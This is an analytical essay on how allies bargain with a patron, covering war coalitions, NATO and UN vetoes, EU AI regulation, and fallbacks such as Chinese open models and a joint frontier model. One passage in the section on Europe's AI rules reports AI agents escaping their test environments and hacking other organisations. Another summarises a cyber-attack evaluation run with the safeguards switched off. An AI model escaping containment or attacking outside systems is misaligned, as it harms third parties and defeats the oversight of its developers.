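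Some payments to allies bought labour. In Vietnam, an American soldier cost Washington about $13,000 a year, while subsidies for a South Korean soldier came to between $5,000 and $7,800. Cheaper machines could replace such troops. But they could not have provided the Arab and Muslim support that Washington wanted in the 1991 Gulf War so that its presence would not look like a return of Western colonialism. Jordan's king could not openly join without risking an uprising, but his country still received roughly $1 billion for what Henke calls "implicit cooperation". Egypt sent 33,600 troops, and the United States forgave Egypt's debt of $7.1 billion.

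Many members of Congress doubted that the United States could win or afford the Gulf War. James Baker, then secretary of state, later recalled that the administration "got around the Congress politically by going to the UN" and answered the objection about cost by collecting money from other countries. Foreign donors contributed more than $54 billion, of which over $16 billion went to coalition members.

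### The coalition of 2003

The United States had no Security Council resolution authorising its invasion of Iraq, so it tried to show support by counting the countries that backed it. Forty-eight nations offered political, military or logistical help, and 38 sent ground troops between 2003 and 2011. Besides the United States, only Britain, Australia and Poland sent combat troops to the invasion, and Poland sent about 200. The published list of supporters included Iceland, Costa Rica and several Pacific island states with no army.

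Henke puts American reimbursements to the coalition at roughly $1.5 billion from 2003 to 2006, or about $17,135 per foreign soldier per year. Some countries got other benefits. Weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the US Commerce Department declared Bulgaria a market economy, a status the Bulgarians had sought for years. Henke is careful about such cases because both sides prefer to keep their bargains secret. The patron wants its coalition to look sincere, and the ally does not want its voters to think it sent soldiers in return for benefits.

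The long list did not make the war look legitimate to most of the world. France and Germany opposed it, and their refusal carried more weight than approval from dozens of governments that needed American help. We would expect this from the example of the two allies. Costa Rica asked to leave the list in 2004, after its constitutional court ruled that supporting the war was unlawful.

Joining the coalition in Iraq did not always get allies what they wanted. Iceland hoped to keep the American fighters at Keflavik but lost them three years later. Poland received almost $1 billion to lead a multinational division in Iraq, but visa-free travel to the United States, one of its main requests, did not come until 2019. An ally's wartime help is soon over, and the patron can then delay its side of the bargain.

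An ally is more likely to win concessions if it bargains before it commits. Henke points out that patrons reveal how much they want partners when they ask for them, while potential partners can hide how willing they are. When Washington asked South Korea for troops for Iraq, President Roh Moo-hyun said he could send them only if the Americans changed their position in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. South Korea largely got its way, even though it depended on American protection. The war was controversial and partners were scarce. In a popular war with plenty of volunteers, the same demand would probably have failed.

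### Loyalty coercion

An ally can also try to shame its patron into giving more, a tactic called loyalty coercion, often by warning that other allies are watching. According to *Arms for influence?*, this requires a patron that believes its commitments are connected and cares what the audience thinks. The ally also needs a good record. The patron can respond by defending its conduct or by sending something visible, such as fighter jets, that makes the complaint harder to believe.

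Taiwan used its political support for the United States effectively as leverage in the 1970s, when Washington was moving towards relations with mainland China. Its leaders reminded Washington that Taiwan had supported the American war in Vietnam and offered the use of its bases, and warned that Europeans would draw conclusions if America abandoned the island. In December 1972, after a year and a half of requests, the Nixon administration agreed to let Taiwan build F-5E fighters. Henry Kissinger said that "the US does not need Taiwan", but he feared the effect of a sudden reversal on other countries. American arms sales to Taiwan rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, even though they made dealings with Beijing harder.

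Kissinger had already decided that Taiwan was dispensable, but he worried about losing the confidence of allies that the United States did need, such as Japan and West Germany. The case is therefore encouraging for a dispensable ally, though a similar appeal would have much less force if AI made all of a patron's allies dispensable at once.

Pakistan was less successful. In 1955 Ayub Khan, the army chief who later became president, told an American official that he could not trust America's word and that other countries in the region were watching. Pakistan then made repeated overtures to China, signed several agreements with it in 1963, and criticised the American war in Vietnam. Washington stopped arms supplies after Pakistan and India went to war in 1965. The embargo also covered India, so Pakistan's disloyalty was not its only cause, but that disloyalty had left Pakistan with few grounds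 for complaint.

An ally that wants to use loyalty coercion must therefore avoid using some of its other leverage. Spain could hardly accuse Washington of ingratitude just after refusing to let it use Spanish bases. Complaints are also risky because an adversary who hears that the patron is unreliable may believe it.

The method also depends heavily on who governs the patron. When Trump announced in 2020 that 12,000 American troops would leave Germany, German leaders described their country as a steadfast ally, but he didn't change his mind. Joe Biden froze the withdrawal soon after taking office. *Arms for influence?* treats the freeze as a response to German complaints, although Biden already valued alliances much more than Trump did and might have ordered it anyway.

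### Friends in Congress

Support in the US Congress may also explain part of Taiwan's success. After President Jimmy Carter recognised Beijing in 1979, Congress strengthened his proposed law on unofficial relations with Taiwan and added a promise of defensive weapons. The Taiwan Relations Act passed the House by 339 votes to 50 and the Senate by 85 to 4. Taiwan's supporters could not stop Carter from ending diplomatic relations, but they limited what he could do afterwards.

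Lobbying can even override the patron's view of its own strategic interests. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, Greek Americans campaigned for an arms embargo on Turkey, helped by the argument that Turkey had broken the law by using American weapons in the invasion. Congress imposed the embargo in February 1975 against President Gerald Ford's wishes. Turkey had a less effective lobby, but it responded by halting operations at American listening posts on its territory. The Pentagon wanted the posts back, and Congress lifted the last of the embargo in 1978.

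An ally can also lose support by lobbying too openly. In March 2015, at the invitation of the Republican leadership, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke to Congress against Barack Obama's nuclear negotiations with Iran. More than 50 Democrats stayed away, and in September Senate Democrats blocked a vote against the agreement. James therefore advises junior allies to weigh the drawbacks of lobbying as well as its potential benefits.

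AI does not directly weaken this lever, because a legislator's vote counts the same whatever the patron's army can do. It would weaken if power over the most valuable things moved from Congress to the executive. The June 2026 ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models began with a letter from the commerce secretary, and Congress had no vote on it.

### Fighting Iran without allied backing

The war with Iran is the best recent test of whether Washington still wants allied approval. Trump did not ask allies for their support before the war began on 28 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that about two weeks later, after Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, he demanded warships from allies and from China, and warned that NATO faced a "very bad future" if its members refused. Kemp (2026), in *Trump faces coalition of the unwilling on Iran*, noted that the president had spent the previous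 year insulting the same countries, imposing tariffs on them and threatening to invade Greenland.

Germany's defence minister replied that it was "not our war", and Japan, Italy and Australia declined to send ships. Trump said "We don't need anybody", according to Semafor. The next day he called the episode a test and said of the NATO allies that "we don't need them, but they should have been there" (Good Morning America, *Trump blasts NATO after allies rebuff his call*, 2026).

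The administration nevertheless kept asking allies for help. In late March Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told G7 governments that the United States did not need their help to reopen the strait but wanted them to help police it after the war. An international presence would show Iran that it did not control the strait, according to a source who described the meeting in Axios' *Trump attacks allies, signals Iran war may end without opening Hormuz* (2026). In April Trump wanted concrete promises from NATO members within days, according to RTÉ's *Trump seeks NATO commitments on Hormuz security*. In late July his administration was urging Britain and France to lead a naval coalition, but McLeary and Webber (2026), in *Allies shrug as US pushes for Strait of Hormuz patrol*, reported that the allies wanted a ceasefire first. The Europeans were also wary because they had been left out of consultations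 before the war, according to Ynet's *Europe resists US push for Hormuz patrol without a stable Iran ceasefire* (2026).

Several allies gave practical help in 2026 while keeping their political distance, whereas in 2003 many governments had publicly supported Washington but contributed very little force. When NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that hundreds of American aircraft had taken off from bases in Italy, Iran responded by accusing the alliance of complicity, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Accuses NATO of ‘Complicity’ in War* (2026). Giving practical help without political support exposed some allies to Iranian anger without earning them much American gratitude.

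The war shows that a president who does not value allied approval can start a major war without it and continue for months. It is harder to tell how much the lack of approval hurt the United States. Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) reports that by late August the war was draining American weapons stocks and political support. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reports that two rounds of diplomacy had brought only pauses in the fighting. A long, inconclusive war would probably have become unpopular even if more allies had sent ships. Washington's repeated requests show that it wanted something from its allies, but part of what it wanted was ships rather than approval.

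The allies did not gain much leverage either. They stayed out of a war they had not chosen but neither ended it nor won a say in how Washington fought it. They made a ceasefire their condition for joining the patrol, and the administration would not agree to one. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports Iran's claim that tankers were hitting mines in the strait despite American military protection.

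### Would a patron with advanced AI still care?

An endorsement, like a vote, has no substitute, so its price falls only if the patron values it less. If the ally would accept no less than 2 for its endorsement, and the endorsement's value to the patron's leaders dropped from 10 to 4, splitting the gain evenly would cut the payment from 6 to 3. If the value fell below 2, there would be no deal.

AI could make allies' approval less valuable, because voters have fewer reasons to want a second opinion about a war in which machines do the fighting and none of their own soldiers die. A patron might also need less help winning over foreigners if AI improved its propaganda. But the most important change could be that the patron's leaders stop caring about allies' approval before their voters do. Maxey, a political scientist at Loyola University Chicago, finds that disillusionment with the wars in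 Iraq and Afghanistan did not undermine Americans' support for broader internationalist policies. In her view, the greater danger to American democracy is that leaders misuse public consent or bypass it.

A large lead in AI would arguably also make allies' endorsements more valuable, because other countries would be more afraid. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from using AI to destroy its independence, even if that fear was mistaken. They conclude that Washington could make itself safer by convincing rivals that it would not use its power in this way.

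They discuss reassuring adversaries without proposing allied endorsements as the means, but their reasoning suggests when endorsements might help. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to crush others. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 60, 70 and 80 per cent, each assuming the one before, which makes its risk of being crushed 34 per cent. If it would attack at any risk above 30 per cent, independent allies could prevent a war by persuading it that the third chance is only 65 per cent, which reduces the risk to 27 per cent. Once the rival is certain that the United States will have the advantage, the same reassurance leaves the risk at 65 per cent, well above the level at which it would attack.

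Patell and Guest also explain why promises may not be enough. The gains from breaking a promise could be enormous, and leaders who are restrained today may change their minds or lose office. Voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign disapproval matters mainly to a state that expects to need others again. A patron that has outgrown its allies could ignore their objections, and rivals would know this when those allies vouched for it.

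Allied approval would therefore be worth most while the patron was pulling ahead and rivals could still try to stop it. Even then, it would matter only if the patron's leaders took the danger of a preventive war seriously and a frightened rival might believe the allies. France closed its airspace to an American aircraft carrying ammunition to Israel in March 2026, and Trump promised to remember it. If France later declared that American AI threatened nobody, Beijing would have more reason to listen than if the assurance came from an ally that had never refused Washington anything.

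## Votes, consent rights and market rules

A veto point is a decision that others cannot lawfully take without a given state's agreement. NATO has many because its members decide by consensus. All members must agree before NATO can invite a new country to join, so Luxembourg can block an invitation just as the United States can.

The value of a veto depends on how much the patron would lose by going around it, not on how important the decision is. Suppose a decision is worth 100 to the patron and one ally can block it. If the patron could get 90 of that benefit through a separate arrangement that costs 4, it would lose 14 by going around the ally, so it would never pay the ally more than 14. If the ally loses 2 by agreeing, splitting the remaining 12 evenly gives a payment of 8. If the patron then finds an arrangement that delivers 98 at a cost of 2, it would lose only 4 by going around the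 ally, and the payment falls to 3, although the decision is still worth 100.

### Turkey's price for Sweden

Sweden and Finland applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Turkey objected that both countries sheltered people it regarded as terrorists, mainly members of the Kurdish militant group PKK and followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen. It also wanted them to lift the limits on arms exports that they had introduced after its 2019 offensive in Syria.

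The three governments agreed to the *Trilateral Memorandum* (2022) in Madrid that June. Finland and Sweden promised to act against PKK fundraising and recruitment and to set up legal arrangements for extradition. The Finnish research institute FIIA noted that the memorandum kept Turkey's demand for changes to Nordic law, but in vaguer language. Every NATO member still had to ratify the two countries' membership, and Chatham House's *Turkey gains much from NATO, but a rocky road lies ahead* (2022) predicted that Turkey would use the delay to make new demands.

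Sweden gave Turkey much of what it wanted. It allowed arms exports again, amended its constitution, and in June 2023 made it a crime to take part in a terrorist organisation. Extradition was harder because courts could block it. Turkey asked Sweden and Finland for more than 30 people, including journalists and publishers, according to Bianet, a Turkish news site. In December 2022 Sweden's Supreme Court blocked the extradition of the journalist Bülent Keneş, whom President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had publicly named. Turkey ratified Finland's membership in March 2023 but kept Sweden waiting. That July, Sweden also promised to support Turkey's bid to join the European Union and its request for easier visas, though it could not deliver either alone.

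Turkey's largest gain came from the United States. It had asked for F-16 fighters in October 2021, before Sweden applied to NATO. According to Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, the Biden administration supported the sale, but several members of Congress would not accept it until Turkey approved Sweden's membership, and Erdoğan eventually refused to give that approval without the jets. The Turkish parliament voted for Sweden's membership on 23 January 2024. According to The Jordan Times' *Washington approves sale of F-16 warplanes to Turkey* (2024), the United States waited until the ratification papers reached Washington. On 26 January it approved a $23 billion sale of 40 new F-16s and upgrades for 79 older ones. The same day it approved the sale of 40 F-35s, a more advanced fighter, to Greece, Turkey's regional rival.

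Turkey probably did use Sweden's application to get the F-16s, as the prevailing view described by Al-Monitor (2024) holds, but that view overstates the gain, because the delay had itself become one of Congress's reasons for refusing the sale. The sale's leading opponent, Senator Robert Menendez, had also given up the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee in September 2023 after prosecutors charged him with bribery. Turkey later dropped the upgrades from its order. It did not regain the place in the F-35 programme that it had lost by buying a Russian air defence system. The Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* shows that the ban and related sanctions were still in place in July 2026.

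TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Sweden's NATO Membership and the Link with Turkey* (2024) argues that Turkey gave up a major bargaining card for something of no geopolitical significance. This is too harsh, since Turkey's air force badly needed new aircraft, but Turkey could use its vote on Sweden's membership only once. Waiting longer might not have won it more. In December 2023 Sweden signed a defence agreement that gave American forces access to 17 Swedish military sites, so Washington was already getting part of what it wanted without Turkey's vote. Hungary, the last member to ratify, did so in February 2024, days after Sweden agreed to sell it four fighters.

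### What a seat on the Security Council earns

The UN Security Council has ten temporary members, which serve for two years and have a vote but no veto. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. A patron that fails to win over one temporary member can therefore often turn to another, which should limit what each member can demand for its vote.

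Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) compares the aid that developing countries received while they were on the Council with what they received when they were not. During membership, American aid rose by 59 per cent and UN aid by 8 per cent. On average a member got an extra $16 million a year from the United States, but about $45 million extra in years when the Council was often in the news. The aid went up when a country won its seat and fell back almost as soon as it left, which makes it hard to attribute the increase to the country becoming poorer or friendlier to Washington.

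Later studies found similar favours from international lenders. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found in 2009 that temporary members of the UN Security Council got more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. In 2015 they found that the International Monetary Fund attached about 30 per cent fewer conditions to loans to these members.

A seat on the UN Security Council may benefit a government without benefiting its people. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010) that members' economies shrank by 3.5 per cent over four years relative to those of countries that had not won a seat. The difference was larger in non-democracies, where leaders can more easily use aid to stay in power.

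A patron can also punish a temporary member for voting against it. In November 1990 Yemen voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that this would be the most expensive "no" he ever cast, and Washington cut off about $70 million in aid. The resolution passed anyway, by 12 votes to 2. A patron made much richer by AI could afford to pay more for such votes, but it would have no more reason to do so while other members were willing to sell theirs for less.

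### Europe's power over AI companies

A government can also refuse to let companies sell in its market. The European Union has gone furthest in applying this power to advanced AI. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

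The first test concerns two accidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which found them insufficient and formally asked for more. The Commission has so far only requested information, but according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), it is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January.

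The Act exempts research, and both accidents happened during testing, so lawyers doubt that it applies. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks properly. If the lawyers are right, the EU can decide which models companies sell to Europeans but has little say over what they build and test in California.

How much the EU can demand depends on what a company would lose by leaving. Suppose an AI company has worldwide sales of 100 and makes a profit of 5 a year in Europe. The largest possible fine is 3, so the company would rather pay it once than leave. But a rule that cost 6 a year to obey would drive it out. If the company is short of chips and could earn 4 a year by serving other customers with the capacity it now uses for Europeans, leaving would cost it only 1 a year, and even a rule that cost 2 a year would drive it out. Scarce computing power weakens regulators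 for the same reason that it weakens a country's bargaining position as a customer.

A company's departure can also hurt the regulator's economy. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country in the spring of 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half over the first two working days. It then recovered, partly because people got round the block. OpenAI restored the service within a month, after adding an age check and letting Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Italy therefore won real concessions with little lasting harm to its economy. A ban would do much more damage now that companies and governments use AI for far more of their work, so a threat to ban a leading model is less believable than it was then.

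### American retaliation

Washington has so far aimed its threats mostly at other European rules, particularly national taxes on digital services and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies treat competitors. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries that hindered American technology companies. That December the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in America, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI company Mistral. The office said it would respond the same way to other countries that copied the EU's approach (Smith 2025, *The Trump administration says it could go after Spotify*).

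The threats continued in 2026:

- In June, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on goods from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.
- In July, the EU fined Google €890 million. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reported. Google complained that European rules had already forced it to remove search features that Europeans liked.
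- In October, the American ambassador to the EU promised "devastating" retaliation if Brussels restricted American companies' access to parts of its market. Meduza's *US threatens Europe with ‘devastating’ retaliation* (2026) identifies SpaceX as the company at issue.

Nearly a year of such warnings did not stop the EU from enforcing its laws and fining Google. Canada gave in within two days. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over its digital services tax, and Ottawa dropped the tax just before the first payments were due. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States and was bargaining alone.

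The AI Act could be the next European law to provoke American retaliation. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, an article for the American think tank ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act burdens American companies most, because they supply most of the models Europeans use, and that this could help China catch up. An administration that accepted this argument could treat a fine on Anthropic or OpenAI as an attack on America's lead in AI and respond by withholding chips or models. Europe would find these harder to replace than sales of Spotify subscriptions in America.

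### What smaller jurisdictions have enacted

Few other governments have given themselves anything like the EU's powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier AI company. It covered rules on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty addressed at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were legally binding. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Most had built up their ability to monitor what models do, but almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on their findings.

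The AI laws in South Korea and Japan may put little pressure on companies. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for the largest models, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties at all. Washington has little reason to retaliate against such laws, but Seoul and Tokyo also have little to gain by offering to relax them in negotiations.

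Smaller countries might benefit from European rules without enforcing their own if companies applied those rules everywhere. This happened to some extent with data protection, because companies that had rebuilt their systems for Europe saved little by keeping a weaker version elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether the same will happen with AI. One side argues that a company can sell an identical model everywhere and give only Europeans the extra documents. The other replies that the EU's code of practice asks for safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by country. If the first side is right, EU rules will give countries like Kenya and Chile little protection. Both are working on their own AI laws, but a company would lose much less by leaving either country than by leaving Europe.

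### How states lose their vetoes

A patron can move a decision to a body where the objector has no seat. In February 2003 France, Germany and Belgium stopped NATO from planning the defence of Turkey against a possible Iraqi attack. The other members took the question to the alliance's Defence Planning Committee, which France had left in 1966. Germany and Belgium then gave way, and the plan went ahead within a week. When no suitable body exists, the patron can gather a coalition, as the United States did for Kosovo in 1999 because Russia would have blocked a Security Council resolution.

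Members can also switch to a different voting rule. EU sanctions on Russia need unanimous renewal every six months, which let Hungary threaten to release Russia's frozen central bank reserves. In December 2025 EU governments used an emergency provision that requires only a qualified majority, and froze the money indefinitely over Hungarian and Slovak objections. Hungary kept its veto over other sanctions but lost its veto over the reserves, which had given it the most leverage.

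A powerful state may leave an international organisation. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and bodies. Leaving frees a patron from other members' votes, but the patron also loses its own vote, so leaving makes sense mainly when it expects the organisation to matter little without it.

The easiest way for a patron to overcome a vote or consent right is often to pressure the country that holds it. In October 2025 the United States threatened tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions against countries that supported a charge on ships' carbon emissions. The International Maritime Organization then voted 57 to 49 to postpone its decision for a year. Other countries give up their rights in exchange for something they need more, as Britain did with its wartime veto over the atomic bomb.

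AI can make several ways of bypassing an ally's veto easier. A NATO decision is valuable to Washington partly because it brings allied troops, headquarters and airfields into a war. If machines replaced most of that help, Washington would lose less by acting without NATO, and each member's veto over the use of force would give that member less leverage.

### What a leader in AI would still need

Advanced AI would help a patron least where the patron needs other governments to act on their own territory. In 2004 the Security Council's Resolution 1540 required every state to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A patron worried about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen would want a similar rule. It could watch foreign laboratories from space or hack their computers, but it would still want local police to search the laboratories and local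 courts to punish the owners.

The following judgements are inferences from the cases above.

| Institution | What the patron would still need | How it could manage without |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Duties that bind every state, especially on weapons and dangerous AI | Its own sanctions, which many states would ignore |
| NATO | Access to territory and a shared command in Europe | Separate agreements with a few hosts |
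| European Union | Access to 450 million customers, and sanctions that match its own | Growth at home, and pressure on individual members |
| International Telecommunication Union | Agreed radio frequencies for its satellites | Very little, because interference crosses borders |

The EU has the strongest position of any ally in the table, because it decides most trade and market questions by majority and bargains over trade as a bloc. That position depends on American AI companies wanting European customers. If they stopped needing those sales, the EU could still keep a dangerous model off its market, but it could no longer use access to that market to change how companies build their models.

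## Alternatives to the patron

An ally also gains leverage from what it could do without its patron, and this leverage may outlast the ally's usefulness. In the invented example, the patron could replace the base for 1, but the ally could still get 3.5 for it because the patron wanted to keep a rival out of the ally's harbour. If the rival also offers 4 for the harbour, the ally will refuse anything less from the patron. The patron will still pay at most 5, so evenly splitting the difference between 4 and 5 raises the payment to 4.5.

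This works only if the ally could tolerate the rival. A country that the rival might invade could lose far more than 4 by letting the rival in, and the patron knows that. The ally could instead build what it needs with other countries, acquire nuclear weapons, or warn that it will collapse without help.

### Turning to China

Tom Davidson of Forethought wants middle powers to help the United States beat China, but he thinks they will get little in return unless they could credibly turn to China, the only possible replacement for American AI. If Washington refused them the AI access their security required and Beijing offered it, Davidson sees no reason for them to keep sending AI chips to America or supporting it diplomatically and militarily. Ultimately, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. He admits that governments are far from considering this today,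 but he expects that to change as they realise what powerful AI means for their security.

A threat to supply China instead would alarm Washington, because American-led restrictions still keep the best chips and chipmaking machines out of China. But the countries that could carry it out have strong reasons not to. Taiwan would be arming a government that claims its territory. Japan and South Korea rely on American protection partly because of China. The Netherlands is far from China, but ASML needs parts from San Diego to finish its machines. A supplier also can't take the machines back once China has them, so it would have given up its best source of leverage for a promise from a government it trusts even less than Washington. And a democracy that relied on Chinese AI would have to accept Beijing's influence over a system its officials and companies used every day.

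Washington has threatened to punish much smaller moves. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, in return for lower Chinese duties on its farm goods. About a week later Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Canadian exports if Canada made a trade deal with China. Prime Minister Mark Carney replied that he was not seeking a free-trade agreement with Beijing.

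The United States may also ask its partners to choose between its initiatives and rival ones. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that would bar members of Pax Silica from joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. Reuters, which reported the draft in August, could not establish whether the department had sent it. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the Chinese organisation has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, and concentrates on infrastructure and skills in the Global South. Joining it would fall far short of guaranteeing Germany or Japan a frontier model.

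The United Arab Emirates gained something from its ties to China by giving them up. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Chatham House considers the Emirates a valued partner of the United States and "not a vassal state", because they bargained with capital, energy and location. An ally that has never dealt much with China has no such ties to give up, and would risk punishment while building them.

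### Chinese models on the ally's own computers

An ally can run open Chinese models itself without changing sides. Competition from these models already limits what American companies can charge. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) compares two prices for a million tokens of output: $1.15 for MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. A customer who finds the cheaper model good enough for most work will not pay much more for a model to do the rest.

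*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI, provides the best evidence on how good the fallback is. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July. The testers asked the model to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser into a working attack. It scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open model. But it never gained full control of the target, which the strongest closed models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

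The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached 28.5.

These results cover only hacking, and nobody was defending the network. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer gets less from those models than the comparison implies. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An ally that keeps a copy of Kimi K3 can therefore give its defenders the same tool that many criminals will have, but it won't match what the United States has, or what China has if Beijing keeps a better model for itself.

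The gap between open and closed models may keep narrowing. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute found open models catching up with closed ones on cyber tasks this year. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, calls this a "rubber-band dynamic" and describes it as the main reason second-tier states still have access to advanced AI. It adds that the future depends on a contest between companies protecting their best models and others trying to copy them cheaply.

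Beijing could end the supply too. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that China could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not using them over the internet while they run in China. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it is not a ban on open models. But Beijing could cut off internet access to models hosted in China at any moment, even though the draft leaves that access unrestricted.

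China can't recall a model that an ally has already downloaded, but the copy will become outdated. In the earlier example, the patron's model was worth 4 to the ally and cost 1 to supply, and a fallback worth 2 brought the price down to 1.5. Suppose the patron's next model is worth 8 and still costs 1 to supply. The ally then pays 2.5 if it can replace its fallback with one worth 4, but 3.5 if it has to keep the old one.

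An ally that falls back on an open model also needs the hardware to run it. Even if each of Kimi K3's parameters takes up only half a byte, one copy fills 1.4 terabytes of memory. That requires at least eight of Nvidia's 192-gigabyte chips, before counting the memory for users' requests, and Washington controls exports of those chips. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open models are both more capable and more politically exposed as a hedge than people commonly assume.

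### Building a frontier model together

Days after the June ban, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that it would cost a group of democracies about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier model. He warns that the individual figures behind this total could be far off, but thinks the order of magnitude is right.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, installed in secure data centres | 275–300 |
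| Payments to regions, industries and voters who might object | 80 |
| Staff, including researchers hired from American companies | 65 |
| Rented computers until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and improvements to the grid | 13 |
| American coding agents | 3 |

The rich democracies could afford this if they all paid. Leicht told Reed (2026) that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion, and that he knew of no treasury that would happily pay its share. The project would have no clear customers at first, and its success would depend on American suppliers.

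Dependence on American chips would be harder to escape. If Washington had just kept American models from foreigners, it would be unlikely to let Nvidia equip a project to reproduce them. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would withhold chipmaking machines, materials and perhaps memory if Washington blocked the sale. Nvidia, which can't make its products without those supplies, would then have a reason to lobby for the project. The demand is modest, since Washington would only have to let a willing company sell. But the allies would be using their strongest leverage to secure chips, and could not use the same threat to secure access to American models.

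The project's other dependence is on coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. These agents already do much of the work inside American AI companies. Anthropic restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones, and other companies could do the same. Until the project had its own agents, its researchers would work more slowly than their rivals and fall further behind. Leicht hopes to buy access before Washington takes the project seriously.

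Holding the coalition together might be harder still. Suppose five countries each pay 20 towards a model that will be worth 30 to each of them, and the project fails if one leaves. Before anyone has paid, staying is worth 10 to each member, so the patron can wreck the project by offering one of them 12 to leave. Once all five have paid and can't get their money back, staying is worth 30, so the patron has to offer more than 30. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of the money, people and computers at the start, in a way that a defector could not reverse.

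He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees, and he would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. Within the EU, one government could hold up the funding because, as Brookings notes, the long-term budget needs unanimity and new sources of revenue need ratification in every member state. Brookings also lists ways Washington might retaliate, including conditions on chip exports, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security ties. Even Japan's Noetra project, which builds models for robots, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

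The projects governments have started are far smaller. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed on a joint public-private laboratory, which should open in the second quarter of 2027. Its initial funding of just over €1 billion is about a quarter of one per cent of Leicht's estimate. Canada's government has committed C$2 billion to computing power, while Meta is putting C$13 billion into a single data centre in Alberta, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026).

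Canada has been the most active organiser. Carney's policy of "variable geometry" is to form a different coalition for each issue, and by September his government was promoting an AI alliance with Germany (Hogg, 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*). Canada also responded warmly in June when the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to G7 leaders. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that nothing binding came of the proposal. Britain said in April that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, but its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, insisted in the same announcement that this would not weaken ties with Washington (Reuters, 2026, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*).

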